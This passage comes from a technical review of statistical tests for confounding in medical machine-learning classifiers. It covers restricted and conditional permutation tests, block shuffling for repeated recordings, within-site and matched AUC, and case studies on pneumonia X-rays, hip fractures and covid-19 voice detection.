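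| Model 3 (both) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The correction brings Models 2 and 3 close together, as it should, but it also removes some of Model 2's performance that did not come from the confounder. The formula fails for Model 1 because the shuffled results are identical, so their standard deviation is zero.

The formal test for confounding performs worse. It takes the standard error of the centre to be the standard deviation of the free null divided by the square root of the number of test cases, which here is 0.013/√2,000, or 0.0003. Model 2's centre is about 250 of these standard errors above 0.50, so the test would indicate that the model had learned the hospital, even though the model had no access to it.

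The standard error is also far too small when predictions are fixed. In this example, the centre of the restricted null is always 0.5 + 0.6(h − 0.5), where h is the AUC for telling the two hospitals apart by the model's scores. If the scores were random numbers, h would average 0.50 across samples of patients, with a standard deviation of 0.013, and the centre would have a standard deviation of about 0.008. The test's standard error is only 0.0003, so it would falsely indicate confounding in nearly half of all samples.

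Earlier simulations could not have exposed either problem. Chaibub Neto had tested the method on thousands of artificial datasets and found the right false-positive rate, but in every dataset without confounding, the confounder was unrelated to both the disease and the input. When r is zero, the misattributed term dr² vanishes, and so does most of the excess variation.

The formula also affects how to interpret the result after matching. If the confounder and the disease are unrelated in the test set, the centre of the restricted null is 0.50 whatever the model does. For example, if half the patients at each hospital were ill, Model 3 would have a centre of 0.50 while still adding 1.5 points to every score at A. The return to 0.50 in the Parkinson's study therefore shows that matching had balanced the groups, which the analyst could have checked without training any models, but not that the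 classifiers ignored age and sex.

In terms of the four claims, the centre reflects how available the confounder is and how strongly the predictions encode it, but does not measure reliance or inflation. The Parkinson's classifiers may well have relied on age, since in the 2019 reanalysis a random forest's predictions still varied with age among people with the same diagnosis. But splitting an AUC of 0.81 into a part from age and sex and a part from the disease is unreliable, and 0.66 may be too low for the disease part.

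The correction does not affect the ordinary p-value, which compares the observed result with the whole restricted null distribution. If the full confounder null is true, the real labels are exchangeable with the shuffled ones, so the p-value is valid wherever that distribution is centred. The restricted shuffle is therefore a valid test of whether the model's predictions carry information about the label beyond the confounder, provided the predictions are fixed, the cases are independent and the groups are correctly recorded. It cannot show how much of the score comes from the confounder, or whether a model that passes would score the same without the confounder.

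### Repeated recordings and other dependent data

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but medical datasets often contain many recordings of the same person. Suppose a test set has 100 recordings from each of 10 ill and 10 healthy people, and a useless model gives each person a random score that is the same for all their recordings. If an analyst shuffles the 2,000 labels row by row, the null distribution of the AUC will have a standard deviation of 0.013, which would be right for 2,000 independent people. With only 20 people, the model's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.13, so it will exceed the 5% threshold in more than 40% of samples.

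Shuffling labels by row fails because it creates data that could never occur. A person either has Parkinson's disease or doesn't, but after the shuffle about half of each person's recordings are labelled "ill". The real labelling is therefore not exchangeable with the shuffled ones. Moving each person's labels as a block fixes this.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) developed a general scheme for such data in *Multi-level block permutation*. The analyst arranges the cases in a tree, such as recordings within people within hospitals, and marks at each level whether the branches may swap. Branches may swap only if they have the same size and internal structure. Shuffling within hospitals and shuffling whole people are both special cases, and the analyst can combine them by swapping whole people within the same hospital.

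They tested the scheme on simulated families. One set of simulations had 36 people in nine families of four. When both the measurement and its possible predictor ran strongly in families, free shuffling gave false positives 10.4% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. Shuffles that preserved the family structure gave 5.0%. Free shuffling was also accurate if only one of the two variables ran in families. Repeated recordings usually carry the same risk of excess false positives, because a person's label is constant and the model's scores for that person are similar.

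Winkler and colleagues then looked for associations between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex in the Human Connectome Project, a brain-imaging study that recruited many twins and siblings. With free shuffling, four small regions showed significant associations. None of these associations remained significant when the shuffles kept families intact, and the researchers found no earlier study that had reported them.

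Restricting the shuffles can reduce power. In the 36-person simulation, power fell only from 49.1% to 47.6% when the data were independent. With 15 observations in blocks of three, it fell from 47.6% to 34.6% when labels could move only within a block.

Repeated recordings also let a classifier recognise people who appear in both the training and test sets. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) proposed detecting this by shuffling diagnoses between people, keeping the same label on all of a person's recordings, and retraining. If the AUC remains above 0.50, the retrained classifier must be recognising individuals.

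Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, applied the test to voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, using at least 100 recordings from each person. Over 1,000 shuffles, the null distribution was centred on an AUC of 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses was in the middle of that distribution, so there was little or no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about the disease.

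In recordings of the same number of people tapping on a phone screen, the real AUC was in the tail of the null distribution, so this classifier had learned some disease signal as well as identity. With more people, the null distributions generally centred on lower AUCs, presumably because individuals became harder to tell apart. The study cites a review in which 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements had split their data by recording rather than by person.

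More recent studies show that a classifier can get diagnoses right just by recognizing the person. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* used recordings of brain activity to detect depression. The AUC was 0.9996 when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.939 when they could not. Another classifier was trained only to identify people, with no access to diagnoses. When the researchers looked up the diagnosis of each person it named, the person-level AUC was 1.000. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers identified individual children from their movements with perfect accuracy, and a whole-person shuffle confirmed that identity was inflating the diagnostic results.

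A formal test for identity confounding takes even more computation than ordinary refitting. The 2017 method shuffles the recordings among people to remove identity, then runs a full set of label shuffles on each version of the data. With 1,000 shuffles at each level, the analyst must fit a million models, which takes more than 11 days at one second each. Dividing the data by person avoids the problem and adds no computation, although the analyst must still shuffle labels by person when testing the result.

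Dependence can also come from the way researchers generate the data. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), which uses classifiers to check Bayesian computations, produces several related examples from each simulation run. Shuffling labels within each run gave valid p-values, but shuffling them across runs did not. Shuffling within blocks suits labels that vary within each block, as they do here. A diagnosis varies only between people, so each person's labels have to move as a block. Test questions written from one template or about one passage also form blocks, and an auditor who treats them as independent will overestimate the evidence.

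## Testing whether predictions depend on the confounder given the label

The partial null, Ŷ ⟂ C | Y, states that a model's predictions are independent of the confounder given the label. An analyst can test it by shuffling the confounder, here the hospital, among patients with the same diagnosis. The test needs only the predictions, the labels and the confounder. Fairness researchers call the same condition equalized odds when C is a characteristic such as race. Shuffling diagnoses within each hospital instead tests the full confounder null, under which the hospital explains all of the model's performance.

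### Shuffling the confounder within each label

In the two-hospital example, the analyst keeps every patient's score and diagnosis but shuffles the hospital assignments among the 1,000 ill patients and, separately, among the 1,000 healthy ones. Each shuffle leaves 800 of the ill patients at A and 200 at B, so the link between hospital and illness is preserved. The shuffle removes any link between hospital and score beyond what diagnosis explains.

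*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. If the partial null is true, hospital and score are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, so shuffling within each group is valid. The p-value is again (1 + k)/(1 + B).

One possible statistic is R², the share of the variance in the scores that the hospital explains.

| | R² with the real hospitals | Average R² after shuffling |
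|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (hospital) | 100% | 13% |
| Model 2 (disease) | 4% | 4% |
| Model 3 (both) | 46% | 12% |

Model 2's scores are related to the hospital only because hospital A has more ill patients, and the shuffled data preserve that relation. With a yes-or-no label, the expected R² from this indirect route is the R² between hospital and diagnosis multiplied by the R² between diagnosis and the model's scores. For Model 2, that is 0.36 × 0.12, or about 4%. The R² values for Models 1 and 3 are far higher than the indirect route can explain, so the test rejects the partial null for both.

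### Weighted shuffles for continuous labels

If the label is continuous, hardly any two cases share the same value, so the analyst can't shuffle the confounder among cases with the same label. Suppose a model estimates the severity of Parkinson's disease from walking, and the suspected confounder is age. Shuffling ages freely would destroy the real association between age and severity, so the analyst has to make some reassignments of age more probable than others.

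Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, compare two ways to do this. The conditional randomization test, which they credit to Candès and colleagues (2018), draws a new age for each patient from the distribution of ages at that patient's severity. Their own conditional permutation test reassigns the ages already in the data. If q(c | y) is the probability density of age c at severity y, a reassignment π has probability

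P(π) ∝ q(C_π(1) | Y₁) × q(C_π(2) | Y₂) × … × q(C_π(n) | Yₙ)

Both methods then compare the real statistic with those from the artificial copies, and both are exactly valid if q is correct.

The number of possible reassignments is astronomical, so Berrett and colleagues sample them by swapping. At each step, the algorithm divides the patients into random pairs and decides for each pair whether to exchange their ages. The odds of a swap between patients i and j are

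q(Cⱼ | Yᵢ) q(Cᵢ | Yⱼ) / [q(Cᵢ | Yᵢ) q(Cⱼ | Yⱼ)]

Suppose ages at each severity follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the average age is 55 for mild disease and 65 for severe disease. If a 50-year-old has mild disease and a 70-year-old has severe disease, the odds of swapping their ages are e⁻², a probability of 12%. If the averages were 60 and 61 instead, the probability would be 45%. For two patients with the same severity, the probability is always 50%, as in an ordinary shuffle.

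Berrett and colleagues run a chain of swaps from the real data for 50 steps to reach a central arrangement, then start a separate 50-step chain from there for each copy. The real data and all the copies are then the same number of steps from the central arrangement. If the copies were instead saved at intervals along one long chain, neighbouring copies would resemble each other and the real data would not be exchangeable with the copies. Too few steps would leave the test valid but reduce its power, because the copies would be too similar to the real data.

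The randomization test requires the whole distribution of C given Y, while the permutation test requires it only up to a factor that depends on age alone. That factor cancels because every permuted copy contains the same ages. An analyst who has the wrong overall age distribution but the right relation between age and severity can therefore still run a valid permutation test.

If the estimate of q is wrong in other ways, the false-positive rate can rise. Berrett and colleagues prove that for both tests the excess is at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all n ages, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The randomization test can reach this bound if the statistic is chosen badly enough. Both tests produced too many false positives in simulations that assumed a linear relation where the true one was curved.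 The permutation test often produced far fewer than the randomization test, but it had slightly less power.

The best protection is to estimate q from other cases. For a simple model with k parameters, the number of extra cases should be much larger than n × k. Auditors may find these cases easy to obtain, because they need a label and a confounder but no prediction. Berrett and colleagues did the equivalent with a bicycle-hire scheme in Washington. They estimated ride times for each route and time of day from 149,912 rides in September and November 2011, then tested 7,346 rides from October. Members and casual users differed in ride time even after this adjustment (p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 copies), while the date and the day of the week gave p-values between 0.11 and 0.21.

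### Spisak's partial and full confounder tests

Spisak adapted the conditional permutation test to finished models. The partial confounder test works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the confounder from the label, and treat the deviations from it as normal with a constant spread. If the confounder is categorical, use a multinomial logistic regression instead.
2. Use the fitted distribution as q and generate permuted copies of the confounder with 50 steps of swaps. The software makes 1,000 copies by default.
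3. Calculate R² between the predictions and the real confounder, and between the predictions and each copy.
4. Take as the p-value the share of copies whose R² is at least as large as the real one.

The last step omits the added 1 that Phipson and Smyth call for, which makes little difference with 1,000 copies and a single confounder.

The full confounder test swaps the roles of the label and the confounder. It fits a model of the label given the confounder, permutes the label, and measures how well the predictions match the permuted label. Neither test assumes anything about the distribution of the predictions, which is useful because machine-learning outputs are often skewed or compressed towards the average. Both tests instead make assumptions about the label and the confounder, which researchers usually understand better.

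Spisak checked the partial test on simulated data. Its false-positive rate stayed near or below 5% except when the data were extremely skewed. Partial Spearman correlation, a common alternative, gave too many false positives when the data departed even slightly from normality or from a linear relation.

The table shows the test's power, from the detailed results in the preprint *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021). Each range covers 16 combinations of how strongly the label was related to the confounder and to the predictions, with 100 simulated datasets per combination.

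| Prediction variance due to the confounder | 50 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4% | 7–44% | 17–54% | 84–100% | 94–100% |
| about 12% | 38–84% | 75–98% | 100% | 100% |
| about 25% | 82–99% | 96–100% | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 cases, the test will rarely miss even a weak confounder of this kind, but with 100 cases it misses a weak one about half the time or more. Both versions of the paper report at least 50% power to detect a 12% confounder in 50 cases, but the detailed results include values as low as 38%.

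These simulations are favourable to the test, since the confounder always shifted the predictions in one direction by a constant amount per unit.

### Brain scans, intelligence and autism

Spisak then tested two models that make predictions from functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. The first predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 999 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project. The second used scans from many centres to predict autism diagnosis in 866 people, 402 of whom had been diagnosed, and had an AUC of 0.71.

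| Model | Confounder | Label variance explained | Prediction variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | period of data collection | 3.2% | 7.1% |
| Intelligence | age group | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Autism | imaging centre | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Autism | head motion in the scanner | 2.8% | 11.1% |

The partial test rejected the null for all four, with p-values below 0.0001. Diagnosis explained 12.6% of the variance in the autism predictions, and motion explained 11.1%. By the product rule, motion should explain only about 0.028 × 0.126, or 0.4%, through diagnosis alone.

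Spisak also used the test to check two remedies. Feature regression predicts each connectivity value from the confounder and keeps only the remainder. COMBAT is a method for removing differences between batches of data. After either remedy, the test no longer detected bias in the intelligence model, and the model's predictions were slightly more accurate. In the autism model, the centre still explained 5.0% of the variance in the predictions after COMBAT (p = 0.009), but only 0.4% after feature regression (p = 1.0).

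However, a p-value of 1.0 means that practically every permuted copy was more closely related to the predictions than the real centre was. If the predictions were independent of the centre given the diagnosis, they would differ more between centres by chance alone. Feature regression had probably made the average predictions nearly equal across centres, which is itself a form of dependence on the centre. The test cannot detect this overcorrection because it counts only unusually large values of R².

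The results for motion changed between the preprint and the version published in *GigaScience*. In the preprint, feature regression increased the share of variance in the predictions explained by motion from 11.1% to 35.9%, reversed the direction of the association, and lowered the AUC to 0.59. The full confounder test gave p = 0.1, so there was no clear evidence that this model had learned anything besides motion. In the published version, feature regression reduced the share to 0.2% (p = 0.51) and the AUC was 0.69. The results for feature regression changed throughout the table while those for COMBAT stayed the same, so Spisak had presumably changed how the regression was done. The published figures supersede the preprint's claim that regressing out motion made the bias worse.

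### Why no test works for every distribution

Spisak's tests need assumptions because of a theorem in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018). Suppose all three variables are continuous and a test's false-positive rate is at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies the null. Then, at any sample size, its power is also at most 5% for every distribution that violates the null, so the test is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

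He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate the reason with a simple example. If you add the thirtieth decimal digit of a continuous variable to two otherwise independent variables, those two will look strongly related and the continuous variable will look irrelevant. But the two are conditionally independent given the continuous variable, because no relation between them remains once the digit is known.

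The proof applies this trick to any data in which predictions depend on age at a given severity. It constructs a second distribution by changing severity by an undetectably small amount, so that its distant digits encode the prediction. Severity then determines the prediction almost completely and age can add nothing, so the null is true. Samples from the two distributions are practically identical, so a test that rejects the null for the first will also reject it for the second, where rejection is an error.

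As Shah and Peters point out, this argument requires only that the variable the analyst conditions on be continuous. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, the analyst can run an ordinary independence test in each group and combine the results. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the partial test for the autism model, and a plain shuffle within each diagnosis would have needed no model of the confounder. It does apply to the partial test for intelligence scores and to a full test with motion or exact age as the confounder.

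A discrete label does not help much if it has too many values. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021), the limit on power depends on how likely the same value is to occur twice. Their bound becomes severe only when the number of equally likely values is much greater than n⁴, where n is the number of cases, but a simple shuffle fails with fewer values. With 100 cases and 10,000 equally likely values, the expected number of matching pairs is only about 0.5.

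Real data are unlikely to have information hidden in the thirtieth decimal place, so the theorem does not explain why these tests fail in practice. He and colleagues trace the failures of a widely used family of tests to errors in estimating how the other two variables depend, on average, on the conditioning variable. They prove that if these average relationships were known exactly, a test could be valid at every sample size and detect any dependence given enough data.

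The test that Shah and Peters propose makes the role of these errors easy to see. In the present notation, the analyst predicts Ŷ from Y with one regression and C from Y with another, then multiplies the two residuals for each case:

rᵢ = (Ŷᵢ − f(Yᵢ)) × (Cᵢ − g(Yᵢ))

T = √n × mean(r) / SD(r)

If the null is true and the product of the regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. This requirement on the errors is fairly mild, because an accurate regression can make up for a poor one.

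But if both regressions miss the same curve, each typically by 10% of a standard deviation, the mean of r is off by about 0.01. That shifts T by only 0.3 with 1,000 cases, giving a false-positive rate of about 6%, but by 3.2 with 100,000 cases, giving a rate of nearly 90%. A larger sample therefore raises the false-positive rate unless the regressions also become more accurate.

Kim and colleagues show that shuffling within bins of the conditioning variable is approximately valid if the bins are narrow and the distributions of the other two variables change gradually with it. Under their stronger smoothness conditions, the excess false-positive rate is at most proportional to √n × h², where n is the number of cases and h is the width of the widest bin. With 16 times as many cases, the bins must be half as wide to keep this bound the same. If the bins do not shrink fast enough as n grows,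 the false-positive rate can approach 100%.

Narrow bins contain few cases, which lowers the test's power. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by shuffling within narrow bins but calculating the statistic over wider ones. The analyst still has to judge how smooth the relations are, which the data cannot determine.

### From a rejection to reliance on the confounder

The null hypothesis of the partial test can be false even for a model that doesn't use the confounder. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, which applied both of Spisak's tests to UK Biobank data, describes this null as the absence of confounder bias, which is a natural but imprecise reading.

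A yes-or-no diagnosis, like a wide bin, groups together patients whose disease differs in severity. Suppose the ill patients at hospital A are sicker than those at B, as one might expect if A takes the referrals. Model 2 still responds only to the disease, but more strongly when the disease is worse. Ill patients now score 0.80 higher than healthy ones at A and 0.50 higher at B. Averaged over all 1,000 ill patients, the difference is still 0.74.

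Among the ill, scores are now 0.30 higher at A. When the analyst shuffles the hospitals among these patients, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.08, so the test will reject the partial null in about 97% of samples. The p-value is correct, since the scores do depend on the hospital given the diagnosis, but this does not show that the model recognises the hospital. Berrett and colleagues note more generally that independence at each exact value does not imply independence within a bin that covers a range of values.

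The remedy is to record severity and shuffle the hospitals only among patients with the same diagnosis and severity grade. But a three-grade scale leaves some variation in severity within each grade, and with enough patients the test will detect it.

Errors in the labels have the same effect, even if they are equally common at both hospitals. Suppose a random 10% of diagnoses are wrong. Hospital A then has 740 patients recorded as ill, of whom 97% are actually ill. Hospital B has 260, of whom only 69% are, because B has many more healthy patients who could be misdiagnosed. Model 2's scores for patients recorded as ill are therefore 0.21 higher at A, and the same gap appears among those recorded as healthy. A test that averages the two gaps rejects the partial null in about 98% of samples, although Model 2 cannot distinguish the hospitals and its scores reflect patients' true condition better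 than the labels do.

A third possibility is that the model uses something else that differs between the hospitals. If A's patients are older and the model responds to age, its scores will depend on the hospital given the diagnosis. This is still a fault if age is also a confounder, but removing the hospital's marker from the scans will not fix it. Comparing patients of the same age and diagnosis would separate the two explanations.

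An analyst can estimate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain the association between the confounder and the predictions. In the autism data, motion and the predictions had a correlation of about 0.33 (the square root of 0.111). Perhaps people with more severe autism move more in the scanner, and the model detects only severity. In a simple linear model, the correlation between motion and the predictions would then be the product of their correlations with severity, so severity would need a correlation of about 0.58 with each if the two were equal. Diagnosis had correlations of only about 0.17 with motion and 0.35 with the predictions. Severity could be more informative than diagnosis, but it would have to be much more informative to explain the association. Since motion is also known to distort this kind of scan, direct use of motion is the more likely explanation for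 most of the association.

The meaning of a rejection also depends on any remedy the researchers have already applied. Chaibub Neto and colleagues derived the pattern of associations that each remedy should produce if it works. If the researchers remove the confounder from the features, the partial null should become true. If they instead match patients so that age and disease are unrelated, the predictions may still depend on age given the diagnosis, because age still affects how people walk. A rejection after matching is therefore not evidence that the matching failed.

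In the Parkinson's data, the matched sample showed the expected pattern, but regressing age out of the features did not produce it. The classifier's predictions still depended on age among people with the same diagnosis. The partial test was the right check here because the remedy was meant to remove that dependence.

### When the test misses a confounder

The test can also fail to reject the partial null when a model uses the confounder. Low power is the most common reason, but some failures occur however large the sample is.

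A test can miss the dependence when the confounder has opposite effects in different groups. Suppose hospital A's scanner is sharper and a model gives its scans more extreme scores, adding 0.5 for ill patients and subtracting 0.5 for healthy ones. The two effects cancel in the overall correlation between score and hospital, so a test based on R² will have almost no power. The test by Shah and Peters has the same weakness because it averages the residual covariance over all values of the label. Testing ill and healthy patients separately would reveal the effect. For continuous labels, He and colleagues describe versions that weight some values of the conditioning variable more than others. They find that choosing these weights to increase power also tends to increase false positives.

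The test also fails when the label and the confounder are too closely related. If all the ill patients were at hospital A and all the healthy ones at hospital B, this shuffle would have no power, like the shuffle within hospitals, and Model 1 would pass while getting every diagnosis right. More generally, any model that reproduces the labels perfectly satisfies the partial null, however it arrived at them, because its predictions do not vary among cases with the same label.

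This becomes a serious problem when the labels depend on the confounder. Suppose the two hospitals have equally sick patients, but doctors at A record borderline cases as ill and doctors at B record them as healthy. A model that recognises the hospital and applies the local threshold can match every recorded diagnosis, so it will pass the test. A model that measures only the disease will fail, because the patients recorded as ill at B are sicker on average than those at A.

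## Stratified, matched and held-out-site testing

Permutation tests can show that a model's predictions depend on a confounder, but not how much of its AUC the confounder contributes. An analyst can estimate that contribution by changing which patients the model has to tell apart. One design compares ill and healthy patients only within the same site, another matches them on recorded characteristics, and a third tests the model at a site that supplied none of its training data.

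### How a pooled AUC mixes two kinds of comparison

The AUC is computed over pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so an analyst can split it by the patients' hospitals. Hospital A has 800 ill and 200 healthy patients, and hospital B has 200 ill and 800 healthy. Of the million possible pairs, 32% share a hospital (2 × 800 × 200), 64% have the ill patient at A and the healthy one at B (800 × 800), and 4% are the reverse (200 × 200).

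| Pair | Share of pairs | Model 1 (hospital) | Model 2 (disease) | Model 3 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 32% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ill at A, healthy at B | 64% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ill at B, healthy at A | 4% | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

For Model 3, the pooled figure is 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.64 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.30, or about 0.84. Its bonus for patients at A helps in the 64% of pairs where only the ill patient is at A and hurts in the 4% where only the healthy patient is at A.

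The gap between the pooled and within-site AUC, 0.14 for Model 3, estimates how much the hospital inflates the pooled AUC, assuming that pairs from different hospitals would otherwise be as hard to rank as pairs from the same one. That assumption fails in the earlier case where A's ill patients are sicker than B's. Model 2's pooled AUC is still 0.70 there, but its within-site AUC is 0.68, a gap of 0.02 even though the model doesn't use the hospital.

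### Combining the sites and putting an interval on the result

If site s has mₛ ill and nₛ healthy patients, the within-site AUC over all sites is

AUC_within = Σ wₛ AUCₛ, where wₛ = mₛnₛ / Σ mₛnₛ

and its standard error is √(Σ wₛ² SEₛ²). DeLong's method, which most statistical software includes, estimates the standard error at each site. For Model 2 or 3 it would be about 0.020 at each hospital, which gives 0.014 for the two combined and a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.73. If patients have several images each, the analyst should resample whole patients within each site instead.

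Weighting by pairs heavily favours large sites. A hospital with 500 ill and 500 healthy patients counts 100 times as much as one with 50 of each. Weighting by precision (1/SEₛ²) reduces that ratio to about ten and gives a narrower interval if all sites share one true AUC. A site where everyone has the same label forms no pairs and drops out under either scheme.

This interval applies only to the hospitals in the test. Suppose five equally large hospitals have AUCs of 0.62, 0.68, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76. Treating them as a sample from a larger population of hospitals gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.77 for the population's mean AUC. The 95% interval for the AUC at a new hospital is 0.53 to 0.87, without counting sampling error at that hospital.

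### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known case of a pooled AUC overstating performance comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia rates were 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUC of three neural networks that differ only in their training data.

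| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, well above its AUC within either hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

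Given the test-set sizes, if pneumonia rates in the test set match those in the whole collection, only about 25% of the positive-negative pairs contain two images that are from the same hospital. The network's within-site AUC, weighted by pairs, is 0.79, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Always ranking Mount Sinai above NIH would get nearly the same share of those pairs right.

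But the hospital probably does not explain the whole gap between 0.79 and 0.93. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that pneumonia is rarer at NIH, yet by the same calculation it ranked about 89% of cross-hospital pairs correctly, against 78% within hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while many of NIH's probably came from outpatients. Some cross-hospital pairs may therefore be easier because the patients really differ, or because a cue such as a portable scanner also predicts pneumonia within Mount Sinai.

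In Indiana, the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), so 0.931 was far too high as a forecast of performance at a new hospital. But 0.815 is at least as high as the network's AUC within either training hospital, and higher than the other two networks' AUCs in Indiana. The AUC fell because the Indiana test had no easy cross-hospital pairs, not because the network had become worse at detecting pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so all three networks' AUCs there are imprecise.

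Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the confounding. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. A network trained on the balanced cohort, in which both hospitals had that rate, scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, the scores were 0.860 and 0.650. With 9.9% and 0.1%, they were 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing which hospital had more pneumonia also raised the internal score and lowered the external one. The intervals for Indiana overlap, but networks trained on the four unbalanced cohorts all scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced cohort. Since the cohorts were designed to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from, this is better evidence of exploitation than the original drop.

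Testing within a site does not remove confounders that vary inside it. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, partly because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia rates on portable X-rays were 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients. This confounder can do little harm because 93% of the portable X-rays came from inpatients, and a model that used only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51. It would matter more if the split were more even or the rates differed more, and the analyst would then have to compare patients within departments.

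### Matching and the hip fracture model

When there are many confounders, comparing patients within groups leaves too few cases in each group, as restricted shuffling does. Matching avoids this by pairing each ill patient with a similar healthy one and discarding the unpaired patients.

With a single confounder such as the hospital, matching wastes data. Hospital A has only 200 healthy patients and hospital B only 200 ill ones, so matching keeps at most 800 of the 2,000 patients and raises the standard error of the within-site AUC from 0.014 to 0.018. After matching, half the patients at each hospital are ill, so Model 3's ordinary AUC drops to 0.66, as in the earlier example, while its within-site AUC stays at 0.70. A matched AUC therefore estimates how a model would perform if the confounder were uninformative, which can be worse than how well it ranks similar patients.

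In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained a model on 17,587 of the images, then matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test set to the most similar image without a fracture, using progressively longer lists of variables.

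| How the researchers chose the controls | AUC |
|---|---|
| All test images, no selection | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

The hospital variables included the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Without any image, these variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. An analyst who matched only on age and sex would have found almost nothing wrong.

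Matching on everything also makes the task harder, because doctors had more reason to suspect fractures in the remaining controls. That could lower the AUC of a model that detects fractures, but not to 0.52. Badgeley and colleagues checked this on a fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built with Australian data. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls, although the Australian records contained fewer variables to match on.

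The result is stronger evidence about this model than about deep learning in general. Badgeley and colleagues took features from a network trained on everyday photographs, compressed them to ten numbers per image and fitted a simple classifier to those, rather than training the whole network on fractures. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the compression may have kept information about the scanner and lost information about the fracture. Gale and colleagues, by contrast, first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution.

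### Detecting covid-19 from the sound of a voice

By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that software could detect covid-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 gave an AUC or similar score above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested the idea for the British government on recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive by PCR. They fixed their analysis plan in advance.

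Recruitment had created a confounder. Some volunteers came from a random survey of the population, but others came from the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected ones. The researchers assumed that the corresponding figures in the general population were 65% and 20%. A classifier that detected any illness in the voice, or even an unrelated trait that affected who enrolled, could therefore appear to detect covid-19.

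Coppock and colleagues trained several classifiers on four kinds of recording. A large audio network performed best, using recordings of people reading one sentence aloud. For the matched test, they balanced 907 infected and 907 uninfected people on age, gender, recruitment channel and combinations of symptoms. The table compares the network's results with those from a single yes-or-no question about symptoms.

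| Test population | Any symptoms, yes or no | Audio network |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Resembling the general population | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched on symptoms and demographics | 0.50 | 0.619 |

Before matching, the audio network performed about as well as the symptom question, which had no predictive value after matching. The 95% interval for the network's matched AUC was 0.594 to 0.644. The result was stable over time, with an AUC of 0.621 on 4,196 matched people who joined after November 2021. Training on matched data raised the AUC on the main matched test set only to 0.635, so the original training had evidently not left a strong signal unlearned merely because symptoms were easier to learn.

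Part of the remaining AUC of 0.62 may come from unrecorded confounders, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. To explore this, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's acoustic features with those of the most similar uninfected person, which should remove any sound specific to covid-19. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. Some of its performance therefore seems to come from something other than covid-19, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

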